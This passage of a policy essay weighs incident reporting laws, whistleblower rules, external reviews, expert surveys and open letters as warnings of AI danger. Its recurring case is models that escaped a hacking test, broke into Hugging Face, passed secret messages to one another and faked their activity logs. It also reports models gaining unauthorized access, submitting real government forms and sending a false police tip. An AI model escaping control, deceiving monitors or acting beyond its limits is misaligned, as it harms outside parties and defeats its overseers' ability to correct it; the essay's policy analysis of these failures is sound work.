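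The hack did moderately well at giving people permission to worry. After July, people who talked about AI escaping human control could point to a police report rather than just a prediction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups, held in July and August, that tested arguments for AI safety rules. The most persuasive story moved from present troubles such as lost jobs to the Hugging Face hack, and then to future catastrophe. It worked with men and women, liberal and conservative. Focus groups are small, and these only show how people respond to arguments a moderator presents, but they suggest that the hack made the fear of catastrophe easier to bring up in mixed company. This effect had limits, since two months later the president could still call that fear a hoax.

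The hack had almost no authority as a warning, because no law obliged OpenAI to stop training and its rivals could carry on as before. OpenAI has since tried to give its internal alerts some authority. When its monitors raise one of their most severe alerts, the staff on duty are supposed to pause whatever the model is doing unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But the rule applies only to OpenAI, which is free to change it.

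## Can incident reporting and whistleblowing raise the alarm?

The public learned about the July hack because Hugging Face announced it and OpenAI then admitted that its models were responsible. No American AI law required OpenAI to tell anyone. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have tried to make such disclosures depend less on luck by requiring developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. But a report can raise an alarm only if somebody notices the incident, the law covers it, the report reaches an authority in time, and other people eventually hear about it.

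### Noticing that something happened

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems three times during tests. It had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a batch of transcripts that staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

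One developer took about seven months to learn that its AI had got into a stranger's systems. A legal deadline doesn't shorten such delays if it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, as California's does. The state makes the largest developers publish their approach to identifying incidents, but it sets no minimum for how hard they must look, and a company that looks less will probably find fewer incidents to report. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes another slow discovery. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay.

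Outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that has had no incidents from one that hasn't looked for them or hasn't disclosed them. When KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped. KQED pointed out that the other developers' silence didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta announced a similar escape within days.

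### The July hack, clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident". The bill gives four alternative definitions of such an incident.

| Definition in SB 53 | Did the July hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury | No. Nothing suggests that anyone took or changed OpenAI's weights, and the hack injured nobody |
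| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true | No. It was the right kind of event but far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but the hack injured nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

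The thresholds that Booth reported, of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion of property damage, come from the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or an AI evading its developer's control. The July hack was both of these, but the damage came nowhere near the required scale. (A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the billion.)

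The deception clause is the hardest to judge. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. METR and Redwood Research found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. Whether it also demonstrated a materially increased risk of a disaster with 50 victims is a judgment that OpenAI makes first.

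Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives the reports, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The investigators published their findings about the logs more than two weeks later. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a better reason to leave out an ordinary break-in at OpenAI than to leave out a break-in that OpenAI's models committed.

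Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. If incidents must be reported only after they cause harm, most warning shots will be missed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the hack.

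### Deadlines and recipients

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses largely the same definition of an incident but sets a 72-hour deadline, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Developers will report to a new office inside the state's financial regulator.

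Illinois's SB 315, the most recent of the three state laws, adds a yearly independent audit to the duty to report. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that none of the three specifies what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could therefore report an incident on time and still lose the logs that would explain it.

The EU's definition is broader. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of infrastructure,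 five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. A panel of independent scientists can also send alerts to the AI Office.

The code explicitly mentions cyberattacks, so the July hack fits it much better than it fits SB 53. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and then a final report. In California the developer reports the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to report anything it learns later. But EU officials also have to keep what they receive confidential, and GovAI notes that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing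 of lessons with other developers.

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the agency that receives the report can't act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or stop a model. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

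The state would also have trouble detecting a missing report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) observes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news stories, insider tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### Definitions that would have caught it

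Since July, most proposals have tried to bring training and testing within the law, but they differ considerably in how much else they would cover. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) gives the definition OpenAI proposed in August, which covers conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That includes the July hack but not a case Hoefer describes, in which an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications without breaching anyone's security. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead.

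In October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a much wider definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had imposed, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks the model into misbehaving, because somebody did give the instruction. They define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

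The visa applications fit this definition, and the models that one of OpenAI's teams caught getting onto the internet in late May very probably do too. If OpenAI had been following these practices, it would have had something to report to the government weeks before its models reached Hugging Face, but the practices are voluntary. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but it had not yet designed the disclosure process.

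GovAI recommends making it compulsory to report near misses. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and checks that developers have fixed what went wrong.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out plans for wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of a model's development. California would also gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power matters most for an alarm, because officials could then act on a report. These plans are still recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

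The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) takes a more patient view. It treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better laws later, since governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work. It argues that California should ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and that how incoming reports are sorted is one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. This approach makes sense if there are years to spare, but the AI Futures Project's forecast suggests there may not be.

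### Why a confidential report is a poor fire alarm

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes the names. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If the July hack had been reportable and nobody had announced it, the public might first have heard of it months later, as part of a total.

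The secrecy has a reasonable purpose. A detailed account of how a model broke out could help someone repeat the attack, and legislators worried that disclosure might compromise the response to an incident. But it also means that only one agency receives any evidence.

Alder and Birch, the two rival companies discussed earlier, would each pause if sufficiently confident that the other would. Suppose that a model escapes at each company and both report it to the agency. The agency now knows about both escapes. Alder knows only about its own, so if it previously gave Birch a 60% chance of pausing, it has no reason to change that figure, and it carries on. Birch does the same. The agency has all the information needed for a joint pause, but the companies behave as they would have if neither had filed a report.

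The agency could solve this by ordering both companies to stop, if it had the power. Or it could announce that two developers had reported similar escapes in the same month. The announcement would reveal very little about either incident, but each company would learn that its rival had reason to worry too, and would know that the rival had learned the same. SB 53 does not provide for prompt announcements of this kind.

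Publicity can also uncover more incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the July hack, developers quickly identified similar incidents that had not come to light. A confidential report to California officials would not have prompted other companies to check their logs.

### What pilots get in return for candor

Aviation has a system that publishes mistakes without identifying who made them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

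The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which can't punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes identifying details. The FAA doesn't use the reports to build cases, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA then publishes many of the reports in a newsletter and a public, searchable database. By contrast, California's confidentiality rules withhold the content of a report as well as the name of the person who made it.

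AI developers already have near misses and small incidents worth sharing. Anthropic had four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Four cases suggest a fault rather than bad luck, and any other customers of the partner would want to know about it.

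AI incident reports would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots' reports. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and an informed reader could often guess which of them had lost control of a model during a cybersecurity test. The legal stakes are also higher. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's Attorney General announced an investigation of the July hack after OpenAI had disclosed it. The investigation may well be justified, but it could make other companies' lawyers more wary of disclosure.

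### Collections that anyone can read

Public collections of AI incidents don't depend on what companies choose to report. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, gathers press coverage of harm and near-harm from AI. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find similar stories in news from around the world.

These collections reflect what journalists choose to cover. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may be in the database within days, but a model that escapes inside a company won't appear unless someone discloses it. Incidents in countries and languages with less press coverage are also easier to miss. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or editors may have become more interested. Pilots' reports have a related weakness because pilots choose whether to file them, and NASA warns against using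 them to estimate how common a problem is. Such collections are therefore much better for identifying kinds of failure than for judging whether the danger is growing.

Incident databases make weak alarms, because an incident usually has to be public before it can be added. Their main value is as a record of past incidents, which anyone can search for precedents when a company calls an incident unprecedented.

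Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting because developers can't see everything that happens with AI. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If somebody released such a worm, its victims would probably be the first to notice. SB 53 lets members of the public submit reports, but it requires the state to review only those from developers.

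### Employees who know more

Employees may know about a danger long before their company reports it. The OpenAI employee who told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" made public something that no law had required the company to disclose. SB 53's whistleblower rules would not have protected that conversation, because they cover disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists.

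The rules also leave out most staff. They protect only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this restriction to late amendments. An engineer who trains models and sees one escape probably doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of the law. But if the state is right that the July hack wasn't reportable, OpenAI's silence about it would not have violated SB 53.

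SB 53 adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. It covers only safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and comes from a catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage apply here too.

The protection is fairly strong for the people it does cover. A company can't use a contract to stop them going to the authorities. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her being punished, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. They must update the employee on her complaint every month and share complaints with their directors every quarter, except with a director whom the complaint accuses. An engineer who doubts that her managers have heard about a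 problem may find that channel more useful than a lawsuit.

CSIS found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act, although the state's general labor law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and former staff, and it can protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it applies to breaches of the law, so a European engineer who is worried about something that breaks no law has less protection than a safety employee in California.

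A whistleblower can also make others feel that it is acceptable to worry. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. People who had no way to assess his concerns could still see that he was serious. Legal protection makes speaking up less risky, so more insiders will do it, but each decision to speak is then slightly weaker evidence of how worried the insider is. Protection is probably still worthwhile, because the public needs the information more than it needs proof of sincerity.

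### Outsiders who see the private version

An outside reviewer can read what a company won't publish and tell the public what it implies. In August Anthropic released a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of its own models. METR received the internal version. One section argued that the models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend.

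Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the published report would therefore have been too reassured and had no way to discover the mistake. METR corrected it without publishing the examples by saying that they pointed to weaker monitoring, but outsiders have to rely on METR's reputation when judging that statement.

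The arrangement depended on Anthropic's goodwill, because the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But a company might veto a harsher review, and people who didn't know the review was under way wouldn't know it had been blocked.

METR had better terms for its next review, which covered the risks of AI automating AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR saw much more internal data. Anthropic could redact information that wasn't already public, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Readers can judge a review much better when its gaps are acknowledged. Announcing each review before it starts would also help, because readers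 could then tell if one was vetoed.

OpenAI set narrower limits on the investigation of the July hack. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had first noticed something wrong in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's failures as an organization. A regulator would most want to know about those failures.

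A government can also do the testing. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. The model had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, so its report was partly about its own judgment, and a tester that discloses its own bad decisions is easier to believe.

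### Too many reports, or too few tests

California's officials have some reason to resist a broader duty. If developers had to report every odd thing an agent did, the few reports that mattered could get lost among thousands, and the staff who read them might start ignoring them all, as the airport porters did with alarms.

The volume of reports looks manageable. NASA receives around 100,000 aviation reports a year and has experienced analysts screen them. By November 2026, Newsom's office put the number of known escapes by AI models in the dozens. Near misses would be far more common, but developers can do most of the sorting, as Anthropic did when it narrowed 481 million transcripts to four incidents. A law could require an immediate report of anything like the July hack and a brief summary of near misses every few months. The federal practices already advise companies to decide in advance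 how they will score an incident's severity.

More seriously, a reporting duty could discourage testing. Managers have a motive to test less if any test can lead to a report and then an investigation. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking ability, and a company that never ran such tests might have had nothing to report.

GovAI suggests trying safe harbors, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Following aviation's example, these could cover near misses and honest mistakes but not an attack that harms an outsider. Governments can also make testing compulsory, as California's November plans would, so that a company can't keep a clean record by not looking for problems.

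The strength of the deterrent is unclear, since the state laws are new and nobody seems to have measured it. Anthropic, at least, expanded its search to more than 3,000 times as many transcripts after finding an incident it had overlooked. But journalists, legislators and its own evaluators were paying attention that summer, and a company under less scrutiny might not have looked further.

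## Can surveys of experts and the public reveal hidden concern?

An engineer who reads an incident report doesn't know whether her colleagues are calm about it or only look calm. With an anonymous survey, she can see how many of them say they are worried instead of guessing.

She can also quote the figure, so she isn't relying only on her own judgment. Grace gives the example that the median machine-learning researcher sees about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

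### Five percent, three times

The 5% comes from surveys that Grace has led since 2016. At that time, AI risk seemed to be becoming a mainstream concern among AI researchers. But according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), it was hard to know whether those who spoke up were a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues sent a survey to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two larger surveys, from 2022 and 2023. Each survey asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good"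 to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Survey | Researchers who took part | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Even chance that machines can do every task by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers' forecast for machines that can do everything moved 13 years earlier. Their median estimate of the danger stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Perhaps they thought faster progress was no more dangerous, or perhaps people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but shouldn't be ignored. Either way, an alarm set to go off when this median rose would not have gone off between the two surveys.

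The median also hides wide disagreement. In 2023, 42% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, while 38% put it at 10% or more. Most researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. A researcher can therefore be sincerely cheerful at work without her colleagues realising that she believes there is a 1-in-20 chance of catastrophe.

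### Forty-five years or 122

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked most participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance within 45 years for every task and within 122 years for every occupation. The gap makes little sense, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

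The medians of the raw answers were somewhat closer, at 40 and 90 years. But some participants gave probabilities instead of dates, and their median probability for twenty years ahead was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations, a thousandfold difference, as AI Impacts points out.

The two versions differed slightly. People who got the occupations version had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have reminded them how much each job involves. Even so, researchers who had already worked out a forecast would be very unlikely to change it by 77 years because of the wording. Many probably had no forecast and put one together on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

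The surveys are therefore poor evidence of when advanced AI will arrive. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording of each question stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, though the two dates were still 69 years apart.

The answers about catastrophe depended less on the wording. In 2023 each researcher got one of three differently worded questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. But every version asked for a percentage. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods discusses another team's experiment, in which people saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than those given as percentages by a factor of nearly a million.

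AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once, and that a person who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair defense of the claim that most researchers take the risk seriously, but it gives less support for using 5% in calculations. A government that weighed the cost of a pause against a risk of exactly 5% would be relying too heavily on that figure.

### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

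Grace's team contacted around 20,000 researchers in 2023. Nearly 1,600 of them, about 8%, replied that the chance of an extremely bad outcome was at least 5%. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero too.

They almost certainly didn't all think so. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, and the team paid people $50 to take part, which gave unconcerned researchers a reason to reply. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5%, so the figure can't be due to committed worriers. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to give higher estimates, so a fuller sample might have produced higher estimates overall.

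The result can be very different when respondents are self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of one of Grace's questions. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%.

It is also unclear whose opinion should count. People who write machine-learning papers know how AI works but may be no better than others at predicting its effects on the world. Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting events but may not know much about AI. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. This may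 be because the arguments for concern convince people who study them, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

A newer panel suggests that superforecasters are no longer less worried than experts, at least about smaller disasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters also expected faster progress. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they expected AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

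The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10% if AI progressed so fast that it matched the best humans at nearly everything. Splitting the question this way makes the answers more useful as a warning, because if progress turns out to be rapid, anyone can see that the higher estimate applies without waiting for another survey.

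### What people think other people think

In 2025 the same institute presented 23% as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. But it had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that progress had been rapid, so the 23% was a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people think. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute changed its wording after critics objected.

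To detect pluralistic ignorance, a survey has to ask people what they think others believe as well as what they believe themselves. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for climate change. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries for *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025). In every country, people underestimated the share of their compatriots who believed humans contribute to climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

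Americans also greatly underestimate one another's support for institutions that would protect future generations, such as public bodies that represent future citizens when legislators write laws. Voters in both parties support these institutions, so partisan hostility can't easily explain the error. People may instead see a government doing nothing and assume that few voters want it to act. If so, slow progress on AI laws could lead voters to think that few others are worried.

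A gap can also appear when people aren't hiding anything, because they tend to guess too low when the true share is large and too high when it is small. Someone with no idea might guess 50%, which would be 30 points too low if the true share were 80%.

The same habit complicates the best evidence about AI researchers. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked 327 researchers who work on language and AI for their views, and asked them to predict how many of their peers would agree. Of those who took a side, 58% thought that AGI should be an important concern for their field, and their guesses about one another were roughly right. That looks like good evidence against hidden concern. But on five other disputed questions the average guess was always between 47% and 51%, while the true figures ran from 17% to 67%. The researchers may have guessed about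 half for anything controversial and happened to be right about AGI. (Those who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.)

A person can also be worried and still think that other people's worries are confused. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Yet 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Colleagues who hear a researcher complain about such misunderstandings may not realise that the researcher is worried too.

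People can also overestimate how worried others are. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters had overestimated public attention to AI in 2025. In Grace's Twitter poll about facing risks, a fair number of people said they more often feared judgment for taking too few precautions than for taking too many. Among people like that, the unworried may be the ones who keep quiet. Pollsters who ask Americans about AI, as many did after the July hack, could test for both errors by also asking respondents what they think other Americans believe.

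### Telling people the true figure

If people stay quiet because they misjudge what others think, learning the truth should change what they do, and sometimes it does. When Americans learned how many others in their country supported institutions for future generations, their own support rose.

Geiger and colleagues tried the same thing with climate change, telling some participants the real level of agreement in their country. This made little or no difference to whether people would change how they lived or wanted their government to act. Participants may have become very slightly more willing to express their opinions, but the plausible range for this effect included zero. Many earlier experiments had used invented figures, which are often more surprising than real ones, and Geiger and colleagues suspect that these made the method look more powerful than it is.

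The most encouraging experiment took place in Saudi Arabia, where the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and two colleagues brought together about 500 young married men in small sessions in Riyadh. Most of the men thought women should be able to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told half of them the true figure for their own session. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

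The Saudi men learned what others in the same room thought, who came from the same part of the city, while Geiger and colleagues' participants learned what people thought across a whole country, most of whom they would never meet. People probably care much more about the opinions of those who can embarrass them. A Saudi husband could also act on the information immediately, with a single decision, but nobody can do much about the climate alone.

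Legislators may be the hardest people to inform through surveys. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and afterwards they were no better at judging what their constituents thought. A poll showing that voters want stricter AI laws may therefore have little effect on legislators unless voters or journalists keep bringing it up.

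### Better as permission than as evidence

As evidence of how dangerous AI is, the surveys mainly show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. AI Impacts argues that people have often assumed nobody in the field does, and that even rough guesses from researchers are enough to refute this. The nearly 1,600 worried researchers would be enough even if everyone who ignored the invitation had no such worry. Opinions from 2023 otherwise add little to what people can now learn from tests and incidents.

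Surveys are better suited to making people feel free to voice concern. A researcher's guess is direct evidence of what that researcher would think of a worried colleague, and only indirect evidence about AI. An engineer who fears ridicule needs to know that the people around her would not laugh, whether or not the 5% is accurate. The 2023 finding about misunderstandings suggests that some of them might, even if they privately share her concern.

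Survey results can also make people more comfortable expressing a view that turns out to be wrong. The language researchers guessed that 47% of their peers thought existing methods, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in their field, but only 17% did. Anyone who learned this in 2022 could feel more comfortable dismissing the idea that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Developments over the next four years weakened the case for dismissing it, although today's models also depend on newer training methods.

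The 2016 survey came closer than most to being a public signal, since by one count it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. But a worldwide median is still a poor guide to what the six people in a particular meeting think.

An AI company could do better by surveying its own staff. It could ask them anonymously how dangerous they think its next model is and how many of their colleagues would agree, then show everyone both results at the same time. To try to measure the thresholds in Granovetter's model directly, it could also ask how many colleagues would have to object before they would object too, although people may not know their own thresholds. The company would not learn from the survey whether a rival would join it in a pause. Managers who would rather not know what their staff think could also choose not to run the survey, much as most of the legislators declined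 to look.

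## What do open letters and expert statements achieve?

An open letter shows an engineer which of her colleagues are worried, while an anonymous survey shows how many are. People who sign a letter may face ridicule or an unhappy employer, so a signature is better evidence of sincerity than a survey answer. But it is weaker evidence of how common a view is, because organizers rarely publish how many people they asked. The same few hundred names could come from a field in which nearly everyone agrees or hardly anyone does. Readers of Grace's 2023 survey, by contrast, could compare the number of worried replies with the number of invitations.

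Signatories can also see one another. Suppose 40 researchers would each sign a public warning if at least 30 others did. If an organizer posts the text and waits, nobody wants to go first. If she collects names in private and promises to publish only once she has 31, all 40 can sign safely. The organizers of the big AI letters also gathered names beforehand, though without such a promise. A March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development launched with over 1,100 signatories, according to Fortune (2023). Grace guesses that the first person to act on a concern often makes the most difference to everyone else, but with a joint launch nobody has to go first.

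An expert statement has to be public to show people that others share their concerns. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues on the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making surrender terms public. They sent the petition through official channels, but it never reached him, and the government kept it classified for years. As a result, most scientists on the project who shared their doubts could not learn from it that others agreed.

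### Four texts and what they asked for

| Text | Demand | Names | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | No leading company announced a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain announced an AI safety summit the following week |
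| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it | Over 70,000 people, from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice | Campaigners were still asking for the prohibition in September 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | None | Over 100 experts | Governments received it before a summit in India |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It made the unusually definite demand that every lab stop, publicly and verifiably, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Alder and Birch, the two rival companies discussed earlier, need almost exactly this. But the letter gave neither company a reason to expect the other to comply, because the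 heads of the three leading labs did not sign it and nobody was responsible for checking. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so for the moment his company could comply without giving anything up. Musk had incorporated a new AI company of his own in March.

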